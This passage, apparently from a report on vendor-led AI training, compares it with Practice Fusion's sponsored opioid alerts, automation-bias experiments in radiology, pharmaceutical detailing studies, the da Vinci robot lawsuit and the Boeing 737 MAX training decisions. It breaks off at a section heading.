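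The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies. Sponsors allegedly chose the guidelines behind some alerts, set the criteria for showing them or wrote the text. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims, so no court ruled on them. Prosecutors said that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but did not estimate how many the alerts had caused.

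Unlike the sepsis model, which performed poorly, this alert worked as its sponsor intended. The main fault was that Practice Fusion presented marketing as impartial medical advice. Poor training didn't cause the harm, and ordinary training could have made it worse, since a doctor who had learned to follow alerts promptly would have prescribed more opioids. A doctor who compared the alert with independent guidelines had a better chance of noticing the problem. Dorsey & Whitney report that, according to the criminal charges, the pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

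Sponsored errors are also harder to learn from than ordinary ones. A weak model makes mistakes in both directions, and a doctor may notice that it is unreliable. A sponsored alert can be reasonable for most patients and favour one product in doubtful cases, so no single alert looks odd. To see the pattern, someone has to compare many alerts with a neutral standard or find out who paid. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, links to a website with more than 400 documents that the settlement made public. The settlement also required an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it.

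### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

The hospital studies show how software performs in use, but rarely how it affects a clinician's judgement on a single case. Experiments can test this by deliberately including wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

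| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost about 37 points. As in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, part of each group's drop may come from losing a helpful hint. A real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would also be unlikely to reach a clinic.

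*Augmentation or erosion?* states that the first ten suggestions were all correct to make the AI credible. A well-chosen vendor demonstration has much the same effect. The experiment can't show how much these suggestions mattered, because every radiologist saw them. A simple variation could test this by giving half the radiologists one wrong suggestion among the first ten and telling them about it afterwards.

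*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scans normal only 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the same scans without AI. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 such readings per condition, but the drop among inexperienced readers is too large to dismiss.

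In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

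The senior residents' trust was also better calibrated. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. But the wrong estimates typically differed from the right ones by about 41 percentage points, and a senior resident would find an error that large easier to spot than a subtle one.

Experience doesn't always protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the oesophagus changed their decisions for the worse in 16.4% of cases after wrong AI guidance, and experts did not do significantly better. A general warning may not protect clinicians either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers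 told them the system was unreliable.

AI can also make clinicians more confident without making them re-examine the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

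### Training that helped

The difference between junior and senior residents suggests that ordinary clinical training protects people from bad advice. Seniors who can already read a report well can check the AI's advice against their own reading. In the earlier formula, their training raises h, the chance of finding the right answer without the AI, and probably lowers b, the share of wrong advice they accept. But the seniors also had more years of experience and weren't randomly assigned to the breast rotation, so the study can't show how much the rotation contributed.

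Practice with feedback can build the same skill faster. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that radiologists got better at finding certain abnormalities by practicing on sets of test mammograms and learning immediately what they had missed. Radiologists see so few cancers in a clinic that learning from as many cases there would take a long time. The exercise didn't teach them to judge an AI, but a hospital could adapt it by adding AI suggestions to some of the cases and making a few of those suggestions wrong.

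Researchers often recommend this kind of teaching without testing it. The endoscopy study suggests giving doctors tutorials based on real cases before they start using the AI. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are most vulnerable to wrong advice and should learn about AI's limits early. Both ideas are sensible, but earlier trials with consultants and students showed that lessons about limits can fail.

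Hospitals can also improve care by changing who receives an alert. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which an emergency department sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients received antibiotics sooner. That improvement can't be credited to better training, since the department had changed how it worked. But it suggests that a hospital disappointed by its sepsis alerts should check whether they reach the right person before it retrains staff.

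### AI scribes and reference tools

The newest hospital tools produce text. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor should correct before signing. Hospitals still buy and install most scribes, so they can decide what to teach clinicians about them. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes a health system that switched one on for thousands of clinicians on the same day. The paper reports how many clinicians adopted the scribe, how much technical support they needed and what they thought of it.

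Those figures help managers plan a rollout, but they don't show how often doctors sign notes that contain mistakes. Most research on scribes has focused on time and burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though most were of low quality.

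*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial in which an AI scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% but made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* calls for more research on the harm from incorrect statements and omissions. If a patient mentions chest pain in passing and the scribe leaves it out, the doctor who reads the note that evening will see nothing wrong with it.

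Usage targets could make this worse. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that studies have found the largest benefits with heavy use, which most of them define as using the scribe for 60% to 70% of notes. Doctors whose patients suit the scribe will use it more, so the benefit may not carry over to other doctors if a manager sets that level as a target for everyone.

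One advantage of scribes for training is that a hospital can easily create a test with a known answer. Two colleagues could act out a consultation from a script that includes an allergy, a change of dose and a symptom mentioned in passing. If the scribe's draft note got everything right, the trainer could remove one fact and add a false one. The doctor would then review the note, and the trainer would compare the corrections with the script.

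Reference tools can bypass the hospital. OpenEvidence is a medical search engine that uses AI to answer clinicians' questions, with links to sources. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) attributes its growth to doctors who sign up for the free service themselves. They can start using it without a purchasing committee asking for error rates or a hospital trainer explaining them, so their knowledge of its limits may depend on the company's own screens and on trial and error.

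OpenEvidence's success figures measure use. The company announced in January 2026 that it had supported about 18 million consultations in December, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. MedCity News reports 757,000 clinicians, but describes them as regular users in one place and as people who have signed up in another. Neither figure measures how often doctors noticed a wrong answer. The trial with 46 physicians suggested that links to sources help them do so only to a limited extent.

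Advertising pays for OpenEvidence, as it did for Practice Fusion. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reports that drug and device companies buy short video advertisements that appear according to what a doctor is searching for. Showing doctors videos they can recognise as advertisements isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since Practice Fusion's offence was to let a sponsor shape the medical advice itself. But OpenEvidence earns more when doctors search more, so it has the same conflict of interest as the chatbot vendors.

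Outsiders could check whether the advertising affects the answers. They could ask about many conditions, some with a drug that a sponsor is promoting and some without, and have specialists compare the answers with independent guidelines.

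## Pharmaceutical detailing as education by the seller

Drug companies were teaching doctors about their own products long before AI companies began training users. Much of that teaching happens through detailing, in which a sales representative visits doctors to inform them about a drug and persuade them to prescribe it. Detailing is a closer match for an AI vendor's course than Practice Fusion's alert, which hid who had paid for it, because a doctor who talks to a representative knows which company sent them. Researchers have also measured what representatives leave out and what doctors prescribe afterwards.

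### What happens in a visit

A drug company representative might bring lunch to a family practice and spend five minutes on a new blood pressure drug. They might say it did well in a large trial, leave a brochure and free samples, and ask whether the doctor has any patients it might suit. Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014) reports that many Canadian doctors value these visits as a source of samples, a way to keep up with new treatments or a friendly break. A common attitude to the sales pitch is "I take it with a grain of salt."

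American law requires drug companies to report what they give doctors. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) found that the median payment was worth about $10 and was typically a meal. But in 2012 companies spent about $15 billion on face-to-face promotion to roughly one million American doctors, plus $2.1 billion on conferences and other educational events. They also gave away samples worth $5.7 billion.

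Free samples get patients started on a brand-name drug, and the doctor may then keep prescribing it. Therapeutics Initiative cites research on a large academic medical centre that banned samples. Doctors there chose generic drugs for 83% of first acne treatments, compared with 21% nationally. The centre probably differed from other clinics in other ways too, so the ban may not explain the whole gap. Google's offer of three free months of its paid AI service has a similar commercial purpose.

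Drug companies can also use data to decide which doctors to visit. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies, one of which used a drug company's confidential data to link sales visits with new prescriptions by 74,075 American doctors. A company with such records can identify heavy prescribers and check whether prescriptions rose after a visit. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues) found that makers of one class of heart drugs aimed their payments at the doctors who responded most. AI vendors have a more direct record, because their own software can log how much each customer uses it.

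Companies also sponsor courses. Spurling and colleagues describe a study of 374 doctors and three courses, each sponsored by the maker of a drug for heart disease or high blood pressure. Six months later, doctors reported prescribing the sponsor's drug more often, with increases of 5.6%, 12.4% and 18.7% for the three courses. The study relied on doctors' own reports. It also had no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

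### How true statements can mislead

A sponsored talk about Lyme disease gives a better idea of what doctors learn from a seller. The speaker was both an academic and a drug company executive. Researchers later asked 75 hospital residents (doctors in specialist training), 22 of whom had attended, how they would treat several cases. Attendees were more likely to choose the company's drug for a case with a serious heart complication, where it was appropriate. For a mild case, none of the attendees chose an appropriate oral antibiotic, compared with 21% of the other residents.

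The residents had apparently learned to use the drug without learning when not to use it. In the terms used earlier for AI output, both a and b had risen. The groups were small, and residents who attended the talk may have differed from those who didn't.

A speaker can produce this result without saying anything false. Suppose 100 patients could take the new blood pressure drug, but it would harm ten of them because they have kidney disease. The representative truthfully says that regulators have approved the drug, that it works for most people and that patients take it only once a day. A doctor who knows nothing else about the drug might prescribe it to all 100. Adding that people with kidney disease shouldn't take it would protect those ten, and the doctor could still prescribe it to the other 90.

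Doctors call such a reason to avoid a drug a contraindication. It is the equivalent of a lesson on when not to use AI, and a salesperson has little reason to mention it. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* reviews studies from Finland, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and France. In these studies, representatives often left out harms, and their inaccurate statements consistently favoured the product.

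*Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety* (2013), by Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues, provides the best measurement of these omissions. They recruited 255 family doctors from random samples in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse. After each sales visit, the doctors filled in a questionnaire about every drug the representative had promoted, which covered 1,692 promotions in total. To count as giving "minimally adequate safety information", a representative had to mention at least one approved use, one common side effect, one serious side effect and one contraindication. The representative also had to avoid unapproved uses and unqualified claims that the drug was safe.

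Only 1.7% of the 1,692 promotions (about 29) met this standard. "We actually set the bar quite low," Mintzes said in CityNews 1130's *Doctors often not informed of drugs’ harmful effects during sales visits* (2013).

A representative who covered three of the four points would fail this standard, but the results for single items are also poor. Representatives mentioned a serious side effect in only 5% to 6% of promotions, although 45% were for drugs with the US Food and Drug Administration's "black box" warning of serious risks. In the two Canadian cities, they mentioned a contraindication 14% of the time, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*. The Canadian industry's own code requires them to give complete information.

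Nobody recorded the conversations, so the true omission rate could be lower, since some doctors may have forgotten warnings they heard. But a warning that a doctor forgets within minutes probably won't protect many patients.

France has the strictest rules of the three countries, and representatives in Toulouse mentioned some kind of harm in 61% of promotions, compared with 34% in Montreal and Vancouver and 39% in Sacramento. But they were no more likely to mention serious harm, and according to Therapeutics Initiative, they made more unqualified claims about safety. A seller who has to mention risks can apparently choose the mild ones. An AI course has the same weakness if it teaches that chatbots make mistakes but not that they often get a particular job wrong.

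The doctors still rated the scientific information good or excellent in 54% of promotions, and 64% of the time they said they were ready to prescribe the drug or prescribe more of it. A quarter of the promotions were for drugs they had never prescribed, so they had little chance of noticing what was missing. If trained doctors rate such visits highly, high ratings from beginners in an AI course are weak evidence that the course covered everything important.

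### What doctors prescribe afterwards

Doctors who meet representatives prescribe more of the promoted drugs, but that alone doesn't show that the meetings caused it. If companies visit the doctors who already prescribe the most, the same pattern would appear even if the visits had no effect. The studies differ mainly in how well they deal with this problem.

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, studied two symposia at holiday resorts for which a drug company paid all the doctors' expenses. In hospital pharmacy records covering 22 months before each trip and 17 months after, average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of the other rose from 34 to 87. Large hospitals across the country did not show the same change, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

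The increases are large, but the study covered only two drugs and had no matched comparison hospital, so something else at the hospital might have raised demand. The study also can't separate the effect of what doctors learned at the symposium from the effect of gratitude for the holiday, or show whether the extra patients needed the drugs.

In Spurling and colleagues' review, 17 of 29 studies of representatives' visits found only more prescribing of the promoted drug, and none found less. Six had mixed results, five found no significant relationship, and one did not test the relationship statistically. All but one of the studies that looked at the quality of prescribing found either that it was worse among doctors with more exposure to company information or that there was no detectable difference. The exception was the study of the talk on Lyme disease, which found better prescribing for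 the case with the heart complication.

Most of these studies compared doctors at one point in time or followed sales and marketing together, so the reviewers couldn't say how much of the difference the companies had caused. They warned that heavy prescribers may attract more promotion. Their only firm conclusion was that they had found no evidence of an overall improvement in prescribing.

The review includes two randomised trials, but neither tested ordinary selling. In Britain, a local health authority told representatives what to say to persuade family doctors to switch to a cheaper ulcer drug. In Canada, a university department trained representatives to teach evidence-based use of antibiotics for ear infections. Neither trial reliably changed prescribing. When American regulators made the manufacturer of the painkiller propoxyphene send out representatives with warnings about the drug,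 sales kept falling by about 8% a year, as they had before, and rates of refills and overdoses did not change.

These three results are too few to show that a sales force can't teach caution, and the British representatives made only one visit. But the results are a reason to doubt that an outside body could fix a vendor's course just by giving the vendor careful content to deliver.

Newer studies draw on the American payments database. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 of them in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* and found a positive link between payments and prescribing in 89 of 101 analyses. No study found only null results. Twenty-five studies found that larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing. This pattern could arise because payments increase prescribing or because companies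 spend most on the doctors who already prescribe their drugs most. The reviewers judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias.

Larkin and colleagues (2017) got around part of this problem by studying rules that individual doctors had not chosen. Between 2006 and 2012, 19 academic medical centres in five states restricted representatives' visits. The researchers compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. Before the restrictions, a promoted drug averaged 19.3% of prescriptions in its class. Afterwards, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 9% of its previous level. The share of drugs without such promotion rose by 0.84 points.

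Stopping visits altogether might have a larger effect. Carnegie Mellon University reports that none of the centres barred representatives completely and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and gifts. Enforcement seems to have mattered, since prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres that regulated gifts, limited access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight. Larkin said that the study "cannot definitively prove a causal link" but was as definitive as possible without a randomised trial. Centres that restrict representatives may also encourage cheaper drugs in other ways. The researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

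Another approach is to compare the same doctor at different times. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) examined four treatments that guidelines discourage or that cost more without working better. It first compared patients whose oncologists had received a payment from the drug's maker in the past year with patients whose oncologists had not. It then compared the same oncologist's patients at times with and without a recent payment.

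| Treatment | Difference between paid and unpaid oncologists | Difference within the same oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, for prostate cancer patients who have no recognised need for it | +17.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Nab-paclitaxel, in place of a cheaper version that works as well | +7.6 points | +1.7 points |
| White blood cell boosters, for patients at low risk of infection | +5.8 points | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
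| A branded drug, when a cheaper equivalent exists | −4.6 points | +1.2 points (could be chance) |

In the second comparison, the gap shrinks by more than half for denosumab and by about three-quarters for nab-paclitaxel. Much of the difference between paid and unpaid doctors therefore reflects which doctors companies pay. But for two of the four treatments, the same oncologist used the drug more when recently paid. A doctor's growing interest in a drug could still explain both the payment and the prescriptions.

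Carey, Lieber and Miller tested that possibility by following doctors month by month. Prescribing followed the same trend among doctors who were about to receive a payment and those who weren't, then rose among the paid doctors in the month of the payment. Over the next six months, the number of patients on the drug was about 2.2% higher and spending on it 5.2% higher. The timing makes it fairly likely that the encounter caused the rise. But because a payment usually marks a visit, the researchers couldn't tell whether the lunch or the message was the cause.

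These effects are much smaller than earlier comparisons suggest. UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016) reported that doctors who received a single meal worth less than $20 were up to twice as likely to prescribe the promoted brand as doctors who received none. The studies covered different drugs and measured prescribing differently, but targeting probably accounts for some of the gap. A small effect can still be profitable for the company. A researcher who worked on the monthly analysis told Medical Xpress (2020) that for many drugs, one extra prescription over the next year would cover the cost.

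None of this shows whether patients gain or lose, but *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) examined that question for cancer drugs. Spending on a drug rose by 4% in the year after a payment, again starting in the month of the payment. Doctors also began treating patients who were less likely to die, which should have lowered mortality even if the drugs did nothing, yet mortality did not improve. The data rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points, though a benefit could appear after the two years the study observed.

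### Doctors who think only their colleagues are influenced

Most of the doctors in Orlowski and Wateska's study believed that their sponsored trips would not change what they prescribed. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) found the same confidence in a survey of residents at a university hospital. Of the 105 who answered, 61% said that contact with drug companies and their promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected.

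Some of the 61% may have been right about themselves, but most must have thought they were unusual. They did not behave especially cautiously either, as every resident who considered free lunches or pens inappropriate had accepted them.

The payment studies suggest why this belief survives. If a visit raises prescribing by about 2%, a doctor with 50 patients on a drug would end up with one more. The doctor would have a medical reason for that prescription, and it wouldn't feel like the result of a lunch. Only someone who compares thousands of doctors can see the effect. If an AI course made people check slightly fewer answers, the change would be just as hard for any one learner to notice.

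This limits what disclosure can do. A line at the start of a course saying its author sells the product only gives learners a reason to be careful, and people who think sponsors influence everyone but themselves have no reason to act on it. Learners who want to correct for the vendor's interest also need to know what the vendor left out, and they can't learn that from the sponsor's name. Disclosure can still help outsiders. Without the public record of payments, researchers could not have compared doctors before and after a free lunch.

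More than two-thirds of the residents agreed that it is appropriate for hospitals to have rules on dealings with drug companies. People who won't accept that they need protection may still support a rule that applies to everyone, and an employer could draw on that support to require an independent test of its staff's AI skills.

### The case for letting sellers teach

Defenders of detailing say that doctors can't keep up with new drugs on their own and that representatives keep them informed. There is good evidence that detailing speeds the adoption of new drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, describes three American studies in which detailing increased the use of new medicines. Places that restricted visits or gifts adopted new medicines more slowly and used them less. Some doctors named representatives as one of their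 main sources of information about new drugs.

Adopting a new drug quickly helps patients when it is better than the old one. When it isn't, or when it has a rare and serious harm that hasn't been discovered yet, patients may be better off if their doctor is slower to prescribe it. A finding of faster adoption can therefore count for or against detailing, depending on the drug.

Economists argue that when a few companies sell a class of drugs at high prices, doctors may prescribe too little of it, and some patients who would benefit go without. Grennan and colleagues estimate that payments to doctors moved prescribing of the heart drugs they studied closer to the best level. Their estimate covers one class of drugs and depends on how well their model captures the drugs' benefits and costs. But the logic that promotion can correct underuse is sound, and it also applies to people who reject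 too many of a good chatbot's answers.

Carey, Lieber and Miller also looked for harm and did not find it. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken payments from the drug's maker moved patients to generic versions as quickly as other doctors did. Payments did not lead doctors to choose drugs that were less effective on average, but that average can't show whether individual patients got drugs that were contraindicated for them. *Nothing for Something* cites research by Agha and Zeltzer in which marketing of blood thinners led doctors to prescribe them to more patients with contraindications.

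Timing may also matter. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite a study that found marketing mainly informs doctors for the first six to 14 months of a drug's life and mainly persuades them after that. AI vendors change their products so often that they usually have something new to explain, which gives them a better case than drug companies that their teaching informs users. That argument applies better to lessons on new features than to a beginner's course on writing clear prompts.

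The defence of detailing is strongest for a good product that people use too little. For a drug that guidelines advise against, or a cancer treatment that brings no measurable gain in survival, the same sales skills make things worse. Doctors can't tell from the quality of the presentation which kind of product they are hearing about, so they need a source of information that doesn't depend on the sale.

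### How far the comparison with AI training holds

Drug companies and AI companies both teach people who will decide how much of the product to use, and both can leave out facts that would make them use less. Most AI vendors' courses mention that AI makes mistakes, so they may do better than a drug representative who mentions no harms. But the published material from those courses includes no error rates by task and little about when not to use AI. These are the closest equivalents to serious side effects and contraindications, which drug representatives mentioned least.

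Omissions are also harder to prove in an AI course. Mintzes and colleagues could check what representatives said against each drug's approved uses and known risks. Nobody has drawn up an agreed list of jobs a chatbot shouldn't do, and any such list would soon need updating. A critic who says a course left out an important warning must first show that the warning is correct.

Another difference favours AI users. When a doctor chooses the wrong drug, the patient suffers, but people who use a chatbot to plan their own holiday suffer from its mistakes themselves, which gives them a reason to check. This protection is weaker at work, where the mistakes can harm other people. Pupils learn the false date on a teacher's AI-written worksheet, and a client is harmed when a lawyer cites a court case the AI invented. These users are in much the same position as the doctor, and they are the people employers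 and unions send on courses.

AI users can notice some errors sooner than doctors can notice a drug's rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 50 people has about a 5% chance of seeing even one case, and might blame the illness. Someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions will get, on average, one wrong answer if it is wrong 2% of the time. But if the error is hard to spot, such as an outdated fee, the user may learn no more than the doctor did.

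Rival AI products are also easy to compare. Anyone can put the same question to two chatbots in a minute, and if their answers disagree, at least one needs checking. A doctor can't give one patient two competing drugs and see which would have worked better alone. But competing sellers still share an interest in selling. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* found that a substantial minority of oncologists take money from every company that makes a drug in a given class, and it found some evidence that their prescribing may still differ. Likewise, the three AI vendors that fund the teachers' academy are rivals, but all of them gain if more teachers use AI.

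It is also unclear how much of the effect of detailing comes from teaching. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a recent review, concludes that the personal relationship with the representative is still the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe, even as companies add digital channels. A self-paced AI course involves no representative and no free meal, though a vendor's workshop for teachers or partner programme for consultants is more like detailing. Sponsored medical courses would be a closer comparison for AI companies' training, but researchers have studied them much less. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a review of research on opioids and other painkillers, found that studies rarely assessed sponsored education directly.

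The drug industry's record is therefore a strong warning about what AI companies' courses might leave out. Drug sellers can omit the most useful cautions for years, even where rules require them, while an expert audience rates the teaching favourably. The record is a weaker guide to how AI courses will affect behaviour, because the best estimates of detailing's effect on prescribing are small and vary from drug to drug, and it can't show that AI courses harm anyone.

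Researchers could use Mintzes and colleagues' method to test whether AI vendors leave out as much as drug sales representatives do. A few hundred learners could fill in a short form after each lesson, recording whether it named a task the product does badly, described a serious error and how to catch it, or gave a situation in which not to use the product. Learners would forget some of what they heard, as doctors do, but researchers could check the forms against recordings of the lessons, which they can't do for unrecorded conversations in a doctor's office.

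## Surgical robots and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases of makers training operators

Like AI vendors, the makers of surgical robots and airliners teach people to operate their products, whereas a drug company representative tries to influence which drug a doctor prescribes. Training also takes up customers' working hours, so a machine that takes less time to learn is cheaper to adopt. Short training can then become a selling point, which gives the maker a reason to believe that a short course is enough.

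### Two supervised operations on a surgical robot

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci System, a robot that surgeons control remotely to operate through small cuts. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, the Washington Supreme Court's majority opinion in a lawsuit over one operation, Owens (2017) describes how the company trained surgeons. It gave them a course and a manual, required them to perform two supervised operations, and advised them to choose simple cases when they first operated alone.

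Each hospital decided for itself when a surgeon was ready. Harrison Medical Center asked for two supervised operations, the same number as the company. Two other hospitals in the state asked for three and four.

Expert witnesses testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. Their testimony doesn't establish when surgeons become competent, and it is weaker evidence than a study that tracks complications as surgeons gain experience. But even if surgeons needed only a tenth as many procedures, two would be far too few.

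In September 2008 a surgeon at Harrison used the robot without supervision for the first time, to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. In 15 years of experience, the surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery. At that rate, he would have needed more than 20 years to do 150 with the robot.

Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and to avoid anyone with previous lower abdominal surgery. It had also warned that operating without tilting the patient steeply, head down, was unsafe. Taylor's body mass index was 39 and he had had three such surgeries. Because of his weight, the surgeon did not tilt him steeply. During the operation the surgeon found a tear in Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery. The operation left Taylor incontinent and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified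 that the complications had hastened his death.

These warnings covered when not to use the product, and they are much more specific than anything in the published material from AI vendors' courses. The surgeon testified that he considered Taylor severely obese and knew he "was not an optimal candidate", so he would probably have passed a quiz on the warnings. If his two supervised patients were thin and had no earlier surgery, as the course recommended, he had practised using the robot but had not practised turning a patient away.

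### What the court decided

Taylor sued, and his wife Josette continued the case after he died. The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon.

The Supreme Court set that verdict aside in 2017 and ordered a new trial. It held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which bought the robot, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so. Owens reasoned that a hospital needs to know a machine's risks before it can decide what to require of its surgeons, and compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual just as its pilots do. The court also held that a manufacturer can be liable for an inadequate warning even if it was not careless.

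The court did not decide whether Intuitive had failed to warn the hospital, or whether two supervised operations were too few. Josette Taylor had argued in the trial court that the company had a duty to train, but she did not take that claim to the Supreme Court. The opinion doesn't discuss sales pressure or suggest that Intuitive had shortened its course, so the case doesn't show why the company required so little training.

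The trial also did not establish how Harrison's other patients had fared. An Intuitive representative testified that, apart from this case, the hospital's robot programme had been very successful. Taylor's lawyers tried to rebut this with a list of 233 robotic operations and their complications. The judge excluded the list as confusing and told the jury to disregard the representative's claim too.

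The ruling divided lawyers. One justice agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but thought a patient could not sue over it. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. Commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, suggested the ruling might apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries.

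### The software on the 737 MAX

In the da Vinci case, the maker gave warnings that the operator didn't follow. Boeing, by contrast, left a piece of flight-control software out of its manuals for pilots. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and Boeing disputes parts of it, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from the company, airlines and regulators.

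Boeing wanted to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres this placement made the nose tend to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this tendency.

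MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. When the sensor's reading was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Every MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, even while the pilots tried to raise it.

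This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It happened again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

### Short training as a promise to customers

Most of the airlines' pilots already flew the previous model, the 737 NG. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decides how much extra training such pilots need, on a scale from A to E. Level B can be a lecture or a computer lesson, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that keeping to Level B was a "design objective". The FAA eventually approved computer lessons that it estimated would take about two hours.

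In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It also agreed to cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required more than ten hours or a simulator. The committee put the potential bill at nearly $400 million, which appears to include aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy. In July 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX, two years before the FAA had decided.

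Airlines had good reason to want this. In January 2020 the world had only 34 full-motion MAX simulators, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew 737s. Running day and night, with two pilots in each three-hour session, that simulator would have taken almost nine months to train them all.

Boeing's managers also defended the goal on safety grounds, arguing that a pilot who might fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon shouldn't have to keep remembering which one it is. That is a good reason to make the two aircraft behave alike, but it hardly justifies saying little about their differences.

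The promise affected the aircraft's design as well as pilot training. The committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In 2014 Mark Forkner, who became Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wanted to describe one technique in a checklist as a basic, intuitive skill. A colleague worried that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots who depended on automation. Forkner replied that this was probably true, "but it's the box we're painted into".

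### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

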